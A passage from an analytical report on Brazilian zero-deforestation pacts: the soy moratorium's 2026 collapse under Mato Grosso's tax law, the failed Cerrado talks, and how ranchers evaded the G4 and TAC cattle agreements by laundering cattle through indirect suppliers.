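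The 46% figure is probably optimistic, because Cerrado farmers have more buyers than Amazon farmers had in 2006. Kimberly Carlson, one of Gollnow's co-authors, told Mongabay that commitments achieve more where more of the sector has adopted them (*To be effective, zero-deforestation pledges need a critical mass, study shows*, 2022). Pereira and Bernasconi (2025), in *Trase*, report that deforestation and other land conversion linked to soy in Brazil rose in the data for 2021–2022.

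### Why the Cerrado got no moratorium

Traders, NGOs and officials tried to negotiate an agreement for the Cerrado in a working group set up in 2017. Brandão and colleagues drew several reasons why the effort failed from interviews, which they checked against meeting notes and other documents.

Campaigners had less leverage over the traders than in 2006. China's share of Brazil's soybean exports had risen from 45% to 83%, and the EU's had fallen to between 6 and 9%. European importers wrote to the traders threatening a boycott if they didn't protect the Cerrado, but no boycott followed. Greenpeace, whose priority had always been the Amazon, stepped back from the talks and left WWF to lead. Unlike the Amazon rainforest, the Cerrado was also little known abroad.

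By 2017 the traders were also disputing the data with maps of their own, and one told the interviewers that 90% of the Cerrado's deforestation had no connection to their supply chain. The industry and researchers disagree partly because they define soy deforestation differently. The industry's analysis excludes land used as pasture for a while before soy is planted, whereas researchers commonly count any soy that appears within five years of clearing.

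An agreement in the Cerrado would also have cost farmers more than the one in the Amazon. The law generally requires landowners to preserve 80% of their land in the Amazon but only 20 to 35% in the Cerrado, so a ban on new clearing there would have stopped much more legal clearing. Companies had already paid for silos and roads in the region and needed future harvests to earn the money back. The working group came up with a compromise that would pay farmers not to clear land they were licensed to clear, and would shut out those who cleared after a cut-off date. The traders say the fund for these payments never reached the necessary amount, while the NGOs say nobody had specified how much was necessary.

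Traders had agreed to the Amazon moratorium without inviting the farmers. For the Cerrado, they insisted on including farmers in the negotiations, but the farmers' associations opposed any limit on soy and walked out. The government of Jair Bolsonaro, who was elected president in 2018, shared the associations' view. The traders were reluctant to make a deal themselves, and it suits them to blame farmers and politicians for the lack of one, so their account calls for some scepticism. But they did face real pressure. Aprosoja, the main soy growers' association, threatened to take the traders' association to Brazil's competition authority over the Amazon moratorium. Interviewees from both the industry and the NGOs understood this as a warning not to sign another one.

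## The end of the soy moratorium in 2026

Farmers' groups eventually took the Amazon soy moratorium to the competition authority, but a tax law in Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy in Brazil, did more to end it. The state assembly's *Lei nº 12.709, de 24 de outubro de 2024* (2024) denies tax breaks and public land to agribusiness companies that join any agreement restricting farm expansion on land that environmental law doesn't specifically protect. A company that joins such an agreement loses its tax breaks at once and may have to repay what it received that year.

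The law doesn't mention soy, but its purpose was public knowledge. *Inicial ADI 7774* (2025), a petition against it, quotes a state deputy who wanted companies in such pacts to "face legal consequences" and hoped to make room for companies that recognised the sovereignty of Brazilian law. The state of Rondônia passed a similar law the same year.

### In and out of court

The Mato Grosso law was due to take effect on 1 January 2025, but Flávio Dino, the Supreme Court justice in charge of the case, suspended it six days earlier. On 28 April 2025 he partly reversed himself and let its main article apply from 1 January 2026, which gave the two sides eight months to negotiate. According to Mano and Brito of Reuters, he reasoned that a state may base its tax incentives on criteria that differ from those of a private agreement.

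Meanwhile the national farm confederation had complained to CADE, Brazil's antitrust authority, that the traders' joint refusal to buy certain soy harmed the market. In August 2025 CADE decided that they should suspend the moratorium, but then postponed that decision, according to Dialogue Earth's *Could end of soy pact lead to Amazon deforestation surge?*. On 5 November Dino froze every case about the pact's legality, including CADE's, until the full court could rule. The traders therefore began 2026 with the cartel allegation on hold and the tax law in force.

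In early January Abiove, which represents Cargill, Bunge, ADM and other big traders, announced that it was leaving the moratorium. An environment ministry official compared what remained to a marriage with only one spouse (Associated Press, *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation*). Abiove said that individual companies could stay in and give up the tax breaks. By July the moratorium's website listed no signatories (Mongabay, 2026).

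In its final ruling on 12 August 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium's legality and ended the court and administrative cases against it, but let the states go on withholding incentives from companies that take part. *STF valida moratória da soja* (Macia, 2026) describes Dino's reasoning as an attempt to balance traders' freedom to buy soy from whomever they like with a state's freedom to choose whom to subsidise. Six justices accepted the moratorium's legality, while three wanted to leave that question to CADE. The court's president, Edson Fachin, would have struck down the state restrictions because he thought governments shouldn't use taxes to punish firms for protecting more than the law requires. States must give notice before withdrawing incentives, so a company loses them only in the following tax year or after 90 days.

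In *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*, Sá Pessoa (2026) noted that Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense.

### Europe's share of the soy

One explanation for the collapse is that campaigners' leverage depended on brand-sensitive buyers, and that European buyers were no longer important enough to Brazil's soy trade. Lucas Beber, president of Mato Grosso's soy producers' association, told the Associated Press that the pact existed to satisfy a European market that now takes less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports.

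His figure is about right, though it depends on what one counts. Brazil exported 108.1 million tonnes of soybeans in 2025. China bought 78.9% of them, according to S&P Global, and the EU bought 6.2 million tonnes, or just under 6%. But the EU mostly buys soymeal, which is made in Brazil by crushing the beans. It took 11.7 million of the 23.3 million tonnes of meal that Brazil exported that year, or 50.2%, according to official trade data cited by S&P Global. The EU's share of beans and meal combined was 13.6% by weight. A tonne of beans yields only about 0.8 tonnes of meal, so the share is closer to 15% if meal is counted as the weight of beans used to make it.

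These figures cover all of Brazil, but the moratorium applied only to the Amazon. Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026), in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon at risk*, put China's share of Amazon soy at 30% and the EU's at 19%, using trade records up to 2022. The EU is still the smaller customer there, but the gap is much narrower than in the national figures.

The timing doesn't fit the explanation well. Europe's share of Brazil's soybean exports had already collapsed by the time the Cerrado talks failed, yet the traders stayed in the Amazon pact for years. No similar collapse happened just before they left. In 2025 the EU's share of soybean meal exports rose above half for the first time in six years. UkrAgroConsult's *Brazil boosts soybean oil exports to three-year high* (2026) reports that the EU bought a million tonnes more beans between January and May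 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while China's share slipped from 74% to 69%.

### What the tax breaks were worth

The tax law fits the dates much better, and the tax breaks were large. *Moratória da Soja versus Incentivos Fiscais* (Bandeira 2025), a report for Mato Grosso's audit court, lists tax breaks of 4.77 billion reais for the signatories from 2020 to 2023, or about 1.2 billion reais (roughly $220 million) a year. Beber told the Associated Press the figure was 4 billion reais a year, citing state estimates. He may have been quoting a total for several years, since the companies in the audit received only about 1.6 billion reais in their best year.

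Even the lower figure for the tax breaks in this one state equals nearly 9% of the value of the EU's soybean purchases from all of Brazil, which were worth around $2.5 billion at the average 2025 export price. Grain traders keep only a small part of each sale as profit. They would certainly have lost the tax breaks by staying in the pact, whereas leaving only put some European sales at risk.

The tax breaks were very unevenly spread, though, with Bunge and ADM receiving more than half of the money. Louis Dreyfus left too, and it had received 55 million reais in four years, or about $2.6 million a year, which can hardly have been the whole reason for a company of that size. Once the largest traders had gone, those that remained would have had to keep refusing soy that their rivals could now buy, and the cartel case might still have come back. The August ruling removed the cartel risk but kept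 the tax penalty. If fear of CADE had been the main obstacle, some traders might have been expected to return after the ruling, but Abiove gave no hint of that in its statement.

Although the state law explains why the traders left when they did, Europe's small share probably still made leaving easier. Dialogue Earth reported that Tesco, Lidl, Aldi and other supermarkets said they were "deeply disappointed" and would keep avoiding products linked to Amazon deforestation, a far milder response than the boycott threats of 2006. Abiove replied that each company would meet the demands of its markets individually.

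In June 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative cited the law as an unfair trade advantage in its legal case for a 25% tariff on Brazil, according to Rausch and colleagues in *Science* that July.

### The farmers' case

Farmers objected to the moratorium chiefly because it penalised clearing that the law allows. A landowner in the forested Amazon can apply to clear up to 20% of the property, but the traders refused soy grown on land cleared after July 2008, even if the clearing was legal. Rodrigo Bressane, a lawyer for Mato Grosso's farm federation, accepts that a company can set its own purchasing rules. But he argues in AgriBrasilis' *Soy Moratorium Restricts Market Access for Those Complying With the Forest Code* (2026) that when companies with most of the market adopt a rule together, farmers have to obey it to sell their soy, although they had no equal part in writing it.

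This objection is serious because the pact worked by having nearly all the traders take part. Their agreement left farmers with few other buyers, but it also looked like a cartel.

Very few of the farmers whom traders blocked under the moratorium seem to have complied fully with the law. In the 2022/23 season, monitors found about 2,500 square kilometres of soy that broke the moratorium's rules, roughly four times the area they had found by 2020 but only 3.4% of the Amazon's soy. Traders had blocked some 2,000 properties, or one in twenty. Bandeira thought it reasonable to assume that farmers had cleared most of this land legally, but Rajão and colleagues cite Abiove's own assessment that 97% of the clearing on blocked properties was unauthorised. Some farmers who cleared without a permit might have been entitled to one, so this figure doesn't prove that all of the clearing exceeded the legal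 limit.

In response to the complaint, Rausch and colleagues estimate that the end of the pact makes about 7,400 square kilometres of legally cleared, soy-suitable land eligible again, mostly on properties that don't grow soy. Owners of existing soy farms could still legally clear only about 600 square kilometres of forest on those farms. The same farms already had 17,000 square kilometres of eligible land not planted with soy, enough to expand the Amazon's soy area by nearly 20%.

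The figure of 600 may be too low. Rajão and colleagues count 8,350 square kilometres of native vegetation that soy properties hold beyond their legal minimum and might get permission to clear. The two teams probably counted different farms and vegetation, since Rajão's team included any property with more than one hectare of soy. If the higher count is right, the moratorium closed off a meaningful amount of land, though still only half as much as farmers already had open to them.

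Rausch and colleagues also compared the prices farmers received in areas under the moratorium with prices in nearby areas outside it, and found no systematic difference. They conclude that farmers will earn little more without the pact and that the traders hadn't used it to fix prices. But a comparison of regional averages could easily miss losses to a few growers. According to Rajão and colleagues, blocked growers sold to cooperatives and smaller traders, usually at lower prices. If 3.4% of the crop sold at a 10% discount, the average price would fall by only about a third of one percent. So the typical grower may have lost nothing while the blocked growers lost money, as the traders intended.

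The producers also told the Supreme Court that the pact hadn't reduced deforestation, relying on a study by a Brazilian competition institute. Specialists who spoke to Repórter Brasil for *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) disputed the study's methods.

### How much forest the withdrawal might cost

Rausch and colleagues project that ending the moratorium will cause 1.4 million hectares more Amazon deforestation over ten years than continuing it would, plus or minus 0.67 million. They took Heilmayr's estimate of how much the moratorium had lowered deforestation rates and applied it to the coming decade.

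The margin of error is 48% of the estimate, almost the same proportion as in Heilmayr's original result, so it seems to reflect only the statistical uncertainty about what happened up to 2016. It doesn't account for the chance that the pact's absence in the 2030s will matter more or less than its presence did in the 2000s. Rausch and colleagues mention that the growth of the biofuel industry in the Amazon could make the pact's absence matter more, but they left this out of their estimate. Its absence could matter less if the traders keep some of their separate promises.

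Starting from Gollnow's lower count, which covered only direct conversion to soy, would also shrink the projection to about an eighth of its size. And if the moratorium pushed clearing into other places, ending it should reduce clearing there. At the leakage rate of roughly 50% that Villoria and colleagues simulated, a loss of 14,000 square kilometres of forest in the Amazon would mean a net worldwide loss of about 7,000.

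Two of the six authors work for organisations that fought to keep the moratorium, Cristiane Mazzetti for Greenpeace Brazil and Tiago Reis for WWF-Brazil, and WWF-Switzerland funded the research. Both Brazilian groups had sat on the moratorium's working group and were taking part in the Supreme Court case when the article appeared. Two other authors, Lisa Rausch and Holly Gibbs, helped write the 2020 study behind the projection. The article discloses the funding and affiliations. The team has released its data and code, so others can check the land counts and price comparison, but not yet the projection.

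Deforestation figures since January are so far a weak test of the projected increase. NovoEste's *Decisão do STF sobre leis que limitam incentivos da soja preocupa ONGs* (2026) reports that in August Mazzetti was still referring to the past year's fall in Amazon deforestation, and warned that the ruling could reverse it in the medium term. The projected increase averages 1,400 square kilometres a year, about 17% of the Amazon's average yearly loss over the past decade, and a change in government enforcement could hide an increase of that size. Soy planting also lags behind forest clearing, so low totals in 2026 would be little evidence for or against the projection.

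### Clean and dirty channels

Most of the companies that left still have public commitments to reduce deforestation in their supply chains. Rausch and colleagues warn that separate commitments could split the market. Farmers without recent clearing would sell to the committed companies, and soy from newly cleared land would go to the rest. A single trader could also split its own sales this way, selling certified soy to customers who ask for it and the rest to other customers.

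This is the same reshuffling as in the toy market in the first section, and conditions in the Amazon are ideal for it. About 97% of the soy there grows on land that farmers cleared before the 2008 cut-off, so committed buyers can fill their orders many times over without any farmer changing what they do.

The same was true while the moratorium was in force, but it still worked because almost all the big traders blocked a farmer's whole property when monitors found soy on newly cleared land. The farmer then couldn't sell them the crop from the older fields either, and the remaining buyers were smaller and usually paid less. A trader that runs two channels doesn't put the rest of the farmer's crop at risk, because it can buy soy from both the older and the newly cleared fields and perhaps store it at the same site. If it pays the same for both, newly cleared land regains its full value to soy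 farmers and to anyone who clears forest hoping to sell it to them.

Abiove's side of the industry would rather see stricter enforcement of the Forest Code. Federal prosecutors already run such a scheme in Pará state, where companies check their own purchases and hire auditors to examine a sample. Rausch and colleagues think this approach would deter less than the moratorium did, because an owner who breaks the Forest Code can later bring the property into compliance, whereas land cleared after the moratorium's cut-off stayed permanently ineligible. Campaigners have gone back to the buyers, and Mighty Earth's *Amazon Soy Moratorium Ruled Constitutional* (2026) urges companies to refuse soy from traders that don't keep to the old criteria, and meat from animals fed on that soy.

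### A law for one market

The EU Deforestation Regulation could replace some of this voluntary demand with a legal requirement. It bars soy, cattle, palm oil, wood, cocoa, coffee and rubber from the EU market if they come from land deforested after the end of 2020 or if the producer broke local law. Importers have to supply the coordinates of the plots. The EU has postponed the start twice, most recently in December 2025, to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for the smallest.

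The regulation is weaker on soy than the moratorium in some respects. Its later cut-off allows soy grown on Amazon land that farmers cleared of forest between 2008 and 2020. Rausch and colleagues oppose moving the moratorium's date to match, because one amnesty would lead farmers to expect another. Unlike the moratorium, the regulation applies beyond the Amazon, but its definition of forest excludes much of the Cerrado's open savanna. It also doesn't cover imported chicken or pork from animals fed on soy.

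The regulation applies only to goods that enter the EU, so traders can comply by reshuffling. A trader can send compliant soy to Rotterdam and sell soy from land cleared last year in countries with looser rules. Importers can't mix compliant soy with soy of unknown origin. This prevents them from passing off the mixture as compliant, but it also gives traders a reason to build separate supply chains. The EU takes about a fifth of the Amazon's soy, and the land that farmers cleared before 2008 could supply five times the amount the EU takes. The simulations in which European import rules saved forest assumed that a trader who sells to Europe would apply the same standard to everything it buys, which the regulation doesn't require.

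A similar rule in China could make a difference, since the two markets together buy about half of the Amazon's soy. The other half would still be far larger than the supply from recently cleared land, so the effect would depend largely on whether the remaining buyers paid less for that soy.

Mato Grosso's law pushes traders further towards separate channels. The state assembly exempted sales that follow stricter rules to comply with the destination country's law. A trader keeps its tax breaks if it applies the European standard only to its European shipments, but can lose them if it joins other traders in applying that standard to every farm.

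## Cattle in the Amazon: slaughterhouses outside the agreements and ranches behind the suppliers

Cattle ranching has caused far more deforestation in the Amazon than soy. Pasture occupies about 70% of the region's deforested land, according to *Halting the expansion of pasture in the Brazilian Amazon*, by zu Ermgassen, Adami and colleagues. Three years after the soy traders made their promise, meatpacking companies promised to stop buying cattle from newly cleared land. Their promise was harder to keep. Satellites can monitor a soy field because it stays in place, but an animal may live on several ranches before slaughter, and the slaughterhouse deals only with the last one.

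### Two agreements in 2009

In 2009 a Greenpeace campaign linked beef and leather brands to ranches on cleared rainforest. Retailers and brands feared for their reputations and pressed their suppliers. That October, Brazil's four largest meatpackers (JBS, Marfrig, Minerva and Bertin) signed an agreement with Greenpeace known as the *G4* (Gibbs, Munger and colleagues, 2015, *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?*). They promised not to buy from any ranch that cleared forest from then on, even legally, or from any ranch missing from the public land registry. JBS has since bought Bertin, and Minerva has bought Marfrig's Amazon plants.

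Federal prosecutors in the state of Pará were pursuing the same companies. They sued ranchers who had cleared forest illegally, along with the slaughterhouses that bought from them, and used the threat of lawsuits to persuade Brazilian retailers to boycott those slaughterhouses. In July 2009 meatpackers began to settle by signing a *TAC* (the Portuguese initials for "terms of adjustment of conduct"), a legally binding promise not to buy from ranches with illegal clearing. Prosecutors in other Amazon states followed. PROFOR (2018), a forest policy programme, points out that this legal action sets the cattle agreements apart from the soy moratorium. Unlike the G4, the TAC isn't private politics in Baron's sense, because a court can enforce it.

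The G4's rules are stricter because they forbid legal clearing too, but the bigger difference was in enforcement. The G4 companies set up systems to check their suppliers against satellite maps, while in 2015 the other signatories still had none. The ban on legal clearing mattered less because few ranches had forest they could legally clear. Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues found in *Brazil's cattle supply chain is contaminated with deforestation* that only 6% of the ranches they studied still had more forest in 2008 than the 80% that the law generally requires.

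The agreements quickly changed what JBS bought. Gibbs, Munger and colleagues examined nearly 55,000 purchases by four JBS plants in south-eastern Pará, which handled 30% of the state's slaughter. Registered ranches supplied 2% of the purchases when the G4 began and 96% by the end of 2013. The share of supplying ranches with recent clearing fell from 36% in 2009 to 4% in 2013. Deforestation was falling across the region anyway, but JBS also became more selective. Before the agreements, recent clearing made no difference to whether JBS bought from a ranch, and by 2013 it roughly halved the chance. The amount of forest this saved depends on what the refused ranchers did next.

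### From calf to slaughterhouse

Suppose a rancher in Pará clears 50 hectares of forest, sows grass and breeds calves on it. A calf born there will probably move to a second ranch after weaning and to a third for fattening, since the average animal in the region passes through three farms. The law requires a transit permit for each move, mainly to control disease. The permit names the two farms and gives the number, age and sex of the animals. But it covers a whole batch, so once cattle from different ranches mix, nobody can tell which ranch each animal came from.

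If the rancher fattens the calf on the cleared land, a G4 plant should refuse it. The rancher can then truck it to a plant that hasn't signed, or launder it through a neighbour with no recent clearing. Ranchers told Gibbs, Munger and colleagues that this laundering was common and accepted. Many said, "The cows are not embargoed, only the land." Both agreements mention these *indirect suppliers*, the farms that sell to another farm and not to the slaughterhouse, but for more than a decade the companies checked only direct suppliers.

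A rancher who owns several parcels of land can launder cattle without a neighbour's help by listing only the clean parcel on the permits. Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues found that 36% of direct suppliers owned unlisted parcels. These parcels made up 20% of the combined land of direct and indirect suppliers but had 40% of the deforestation.

Investigators have traced cattle along these routes. Human Rights Watch's *Delay on Tracing Cattle Endangers Brazil's Amazon* (2026) describes five cases in which illegal ranches inside protected areas sold cattle to ranches outside them, which then supplied JBS. Greenpeace used transit records to trace cattle from a farm under government embargo to JBS. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2024) followed cattle from 58 illegal farms in the Apyterewa Indigenous Territory and found that many passed through two or more farms before slaughter. In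 all these cases the animals moved with official permits. Because the investigators were looking for offenders, these cases can't be used to estimate how common laundering is.

### No average effect by 2014

Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017), in *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage*, tested whether the agreements affected the forest itself in Pará and Mato Grosso. Slaughterhouses came under the agreements at different times, as more companies signed and as signatories bought plants from other firms. This let the researchers compare areas around plants already under an agreement with areas around plants not yet under one, using data from 2007 to 2015.

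By the end of 2014, the agreements had made no difference, on average, to forest cover around the signatories' plants. Ranches that had joined the land registry early avoided about 6% of their deforestation, but forest loss on ranches that registered later rose enough to cancel this reduction.

Alix-Garcia and Gibbs call this leakage, and it may well be. A rancher could register one property, avoid clearing forest there, and clear another that slaughterhouses couldn't yet monitor. But ranchers chose when to register, and those planning to clear forest had good reason to wait. That could produce the same pattern even if the agreements didn't change how much forest anyone cleared. The net effect on the forest is zero under either explanation. But if it was leakage, some ranchers had already responded to the agreements, and better monitoring could turn that response into a real reduction in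 deforestation.

### Less clearing where the G4 buys more

Levy, Cammelli and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in a later study, *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon could be halved* (2023). They estimated the G4 companies' share of each area's cattle market and examined how clearing varied with that share from 2010 to 2018. They concluded that the G4 reduced clearing for cattle by 15% (±8 percentage points), or 7,000 square kilometres of forest (±4,000). The reduction was concentrated where the G4 had a large market share. If every slaughterhouse had adopted and enforced an equally good rule, clearing could have fallen by 51% (±28 points).

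The 15% would be too high if clearing leaked into places where the G4 was weak, since those places serve as the comparison. The 51% is even less certain, because it extends a pattern found under partial coverage to a market in which ranchers have no other buyer. It could be too low, since a refused rancher could no longer sell to a less demanding plant, or too high, since laundering would become more attractive if it were the only way left to sell the cattle.

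The prosecutors may also deserve some of the credit. Zu Ermgassen, Adami and colleagues attribute the same 15% to the TAC, the prosecutors' agreement. Levy's team measured the effect of the G4, but JBS had signed both agreements, and it is hard to know how carefully the company would have checked its suppliers if it hadn't also faced lawsuits.

Holly Gibbs worked on both studies, and they differ partly because of timing. Slaughterhouses check ranches against the previous year's satellite maps, and for the first two years those maps still included clearing from before the agreements. Gibbs, Munger and colleagues therefore didn't expect a full response until 2012. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs measured the effect up to the end of 2014, so they had only three years of data from 2012 on, while Levy's team had seven.

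The two studies also measured different things. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs averaged over the G4 and the TAC, and many TAC signatories weren't monitoring anyone. They looked at the land around signatory plants, where rival plants may also have been buying, whereas Levy's team accounted for the G4 companies' market share. An effect near the low end of Levy's range, 7%, could easily go undetected in another dataset. The results are compatible if the agreements as a whole achieved little in their first five years and the G4 later achieved something where its market share was large enough.

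### Comparing the two exits

Levy's doctoral thesis, *Can companies end deforestation?* (2022), compares selling to plants outside the G4 with laundering. One chapter uses Pará's transit permits from 2014 to 2020 to classify about 52,000 ranches by whom they mostly supplied, and compares this classification with satellite records of the ranches' clearing.

| How ranches in Pará mostly sold their cattle | Share that cleared forest, 2010–2020 | Forest cleared (km²) |
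|---|---|---|
| Directly to G4 plants | 34% | 230 |
| To G4 plants through other ranches | 50% | 963 |
| Directly to other plants and exporters | 40% | 2,227 |
| To other plants and exporters through other ranches | 48% | 2,276 |

Direct suppliers to the G4 were less likely to clear forest than direct suppliers to other plants, though the two groups had not differed significantly in 2009. The G4's direct suppliers had less forest left to clear, but the gap remained when Levy controlled for this.

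Ranches outside the G4's supply chains cleared about 4,500 square kilometres, nearly five times as much as the G4's indirect suppliers. Part of the difference is because non-G4 supply chains handle about twice as many cattle as the G4's. By a rough calculation, the ranches outside the G4's chains cleared a little under twice as much forest per animal sold.

Very little of this clearing looks like leakage, though. The G4's direct suppliers were no more likely to leave after clearing forest, as they should have been if the G4 had driven ranchers to other plants. Of those who had cleared, 18% were in other supply chains the next year, compared with 19% of those who hadn't. But those who had cleared were more likely to turn to laundering, with 10% supplying the G4 through other ranches a year later, compared with 4% of the rest. So the plants outside the G4 were mainly a coverage gap, where ranchers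 went on clearing as they always had. The smaller route through other ranches showed signs of leakage, but much of the clearing there probably isn't leakage either, because the G4's indirect suppliers already cleared more than other indirect suppliers before the agreement.

Levy suggests that laundering cattle is easier than selling to plants outside the G4. Those plants tend to pay less and may be further away, and in south-western Pará the G4 companies buy most of the cattle. A rancher with a second property, or a friend or relative with a clean one, hardly has to change anything. Many ranchers didn't need to do either, since 45% of the direct suppliers who cleared forest still sold directly to a G4 plant the following year.

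The permits begin only in 2014, more than four years after the G4 agreement. A rancher who left for another buyer in 2010 and stayed there would look in the data like one who had never supplied the G4. Some of what looks like a coverage gap could therefore be early leakage to other plants. The thesis also matched only 40% of the ranches in the permits to a map, and indirect suppliers were probably the most likely to be missing. Levy thinks direct suppliers saved more forest than was lost to leakage, but doesn't consider this established.

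Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about where the problem lies. They linked signatory slaughterhouses in Pará and Mato Grosso to about 9,200 square kilometres of clearing between 2009 and 2017, and found 81% of it on properties that the slaughterhouses didn't monitor. Most of the disagreement comes from definitions. Levy counts a ranch as an indirect G4 supplier only if more than half of its sales go to the G4's direct suppliers. Gibbs and colleagues count a ranch after a single sale, and they include TAC plants and the unlisted parcels. By their definition, 88% of the ranches they mapped supplied a signatory in some way. A breeder who sells a few calves to a JBS supplier and the rest elsewhere therefore counts as an indirect supplier for Gibbs and colleagues but not for Levy.

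Their figure that 80% of the cattle killed at signatory plants had a link to deforestation also needs careful reading. It includes a supplier's whole herd if any ranch the supplier bought from had cleared forest. By this measure, 17.8 million animals from suppliers that hadn't cleared any forest themselves were "contaminated", but those suppliers had bought only 3.6 million animals from ranches that had. Without tags, a buyer can't tell which animals came from those ranches.

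Besides passing through slaughterhouses outside the agreements or ranches behind the suppliers, leakage can occur when ranching moves elsewhere. Moffette and Gibbs found extra clearing near the Cerrado boundary, which they attribute to competition for land as the cattle agreements pushed ranching into areas where soy had recently expanded. Levy's chapter covers only Pará, so it would not capture this movement.

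### Beef for export and beef for Brazil

Company commitments cover 82% of the beef exported from the Brazilian Amazon but leave out much of what Brazilians eat, according to a University of Cambridge article. The article also puts the G4's share alone at over 99% of cattle exports, which contradicts the 82% figure. Brazilians eat more than 70% of the country's beef, so high coverage of exports matters much less for beef than it would for soy.

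Pará's cattle are split roughly equally among three groups of slaughterhouses. G4 plants handle 32% of the state's cattle, by Levy's count, and 45% of its exports. Zu Ermgassen, Adami and colleagues estimate that plants with no TAC slaughter another third. The rest go to plants that have signed a TAC but not the G4. Even together, the signatories' share is well below the soy moratorium's coverage.

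Reshuffling is easy even when plants outside the agreements have only a third of the market. Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues found recent clearing on 22% of the ranches in Pará that sold directly to signatories and on 27% of the ranches that supplied those direct sellers. If every signatory had refused all cattle from the ranches with recent clearing, the plants outside the agreements could have taken most or all of them. The G4 probably did better than the toy market in the first section suggests, because switching buyers costs ranchers money, especially where the G4 companies buy nearly all the cattle.

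Slaughterhouses have little reason to sign a TAC now, because signing brings audits and legal risk that rivals avoid by not signing. Audits found that in 2023 an average of 12% of signatories' purchases broke the rules. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues suggest rewarding signatories with domestic demand, for instance by adding the TAC to the purchasing rules of supermarkets and of Brazil's school meal programme, which spends about $500 million a year.

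Some clearing is beyond any beef buyer's influence. Even when researchers include indirect suppliers, they can link only 29% of the Amazon's deforestation to particular cattle supply chains. Some of the rest can't be traced because of bad records and unregistered sales. But some people clear public forest and put a few cattle on it mainly to claim the land, and they may not care much who buys the beef.

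### What evasion costs

Brazil's official register of employers who have used forced labour, known as the "Dirty List", offers a cleaner test of how ranchers respond to being shut out, because the date each rancher was added is known. The labour ministry updates the list every six months and removes employers after two years if they have paid their fines and passed an inspection. The G4 companies promised not to buy from anyone on it.

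The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Modern slavery contaminates global supply chains for Brazilian beef and leather* describes a study led by Tara Mittelberg that compared the sales of 121 listed ranchers with those of more than 555,000 others in four Amazon states between 2011 and 2022. Listed ranchers sold either to slaughterhouses outside the G4 or to clean ranches that passed the cattle on to G4 plants. They sold about as much to these ranches as they had sold to G4 plants before being listed. Within six months of leaving the list, they had returned to their earlier sales patterns.

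The G4 companies may well have kept the literal terms of their promise. JBS told Repórter Brasil that it blocks every producer on the list (*New cases reinforce link between slave labor and major Brazilian meatpackers*, 2025). Juliana Brandão found in *Behind the Cattle Industry* (2024) that slaughterhouses in Pará avoid buying directly from ranches with forced labour.

Interviews with people in the trade put the cost of laundering at 1 to 14% of the finished animal's value, or $10 to $140 for an animal worth $1,000. That comes out of the rancher's profit, but it is far less than the loss of the market. Whether it would deter someone from clearing forest depends on what the new pasture is worth. Ranchers who clear land aren't exactly comparable to listed employers, because they may face the cost for as long as the G4 lasts, whereas a listed employer can escape it after two years. Unlike the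 clearing ranchers in Levy's data, the listed employers used both exits, but there were only 121 of them, and a public listing by name is harder to hide from a buyer than a patch of cleared forest.

### Tagging the herd

Numbered ear tags would make laundering much harder, because a slaughterhouse could look up every ranch where an animal had lived. In November 2023, Governo do Estado do Pará's *Decreto nº 3.533* (2023) ordered tags for all cattle in the state by December 2026. From January 2026, ranchers would have to tag any animal they moved, and a year later the rest of the herd, according to the state news service Agência Pará.

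On 1 December 2025, Pará was still reminding ranchers of the January deadline (Lima, *From January 1st, only cattle and buffalo with individual identification*, 2025). The next day the governor issued a decree that moved it to 31 December 2030 (Governo do Estado do Pará, *Decreto nº 5.074*, 2025). The federal agriculture ministry has its own national plan, which runs until 2032 (Ministério da Agricultura e Pecuária, *Plano Estratégico 2025*, 2024).

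Only 0.2% of Pará's cattle had tags in 2025. Giusti (2026), in *Projetos ampliam rastreabilidade bovina e requalificação de produtores no Pará*, reports on a 20-month pilot in which the environmental group Amigos da Terra offered ranchers 70,000 tags and 26,000 animals were identified. The group thinks extending the scheme, especially through mid-sized slaughterhouses, could raise the tagged share to 30.2% by 2030, or about 7.5 million animals. That would still leave more than two-thirds of the herd without tags in the year of the new deadline.

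Tags also have to be traceable to a piece of land. In Pará, only about 20% of transit permits carry the ranch's land registry number, according to a state livestock agency figure cited by Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues. Linking the permits to the registry was still a proposal in September 2026, when *Cadastro Ambiental e Guia de Trânsito podem rastrear origem do gado* (Queiroz, 2026) described a coalition of farming and environmental groups arguing for it.

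The remaining G4 companies have promised to extend their rules to indirect suppliers, and JBS has begun checking some of them. Brazil's banking federation planned to make such checks a condition of credit for slaughterhouses from 2025. The EU's deforestation regulation requires exporters to trace cattle back to the ranch of birth. In *JBS caught buying cattle from farms in Amazon*, the campaign group Mighty Earth counts more than 1,090 square kilometres cleared between August 2023 and September 2025 on properties supplying JBS, Marfrig and Minerva. This total doesn't measure breaches of the G4 agreement, because it includes clearing in the Cerrado, where the agreement doesn't apply.

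Better tracing wouldn't constrain slaughterhouses that haven't signed the agreements, and it might send them more cattle. It would also hurt indirect suppliers most, because they tend to be smaller than direct ones and have less money to bring their land into compliance. Levy counts about 29,000 ranches in Pará that are mainly indirect suppliers, and expects strong resistance if companies exclude them. He favors bringing more slaughterhouses under rules like the G4's and helping small ranchers comply as the rules expand.

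Help may not be enough to persuade them. Giusti also describes a Solidaridad Foundation project in the Tuerê settlement that tried to bring family farms back into compliance so that they could regain access to buyers. Its staff visited 96 properties, where six farmers agreed to take part, 73 refused and 17 were undecided. Thirty-eight farmers said they would join only if the rules on restoring forest changed. For 23 of them, the only obstacle was having to give up pasture they had just paid to improve, the most productive on the farm.

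## What 169 campaigns did to land use in Brazil

The soy moratorium and the cattle agreements grew out of campaigns, but few campaigns end in a pact that binds most of an industry. Many consist only of a report that names a company and traces some land clearing to its suppliers. Oberthür, an economist at the Paris School of Economics, estimated how such campaigns affected land use, controlling for the agreements already in force.

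### From a named company to a municipality

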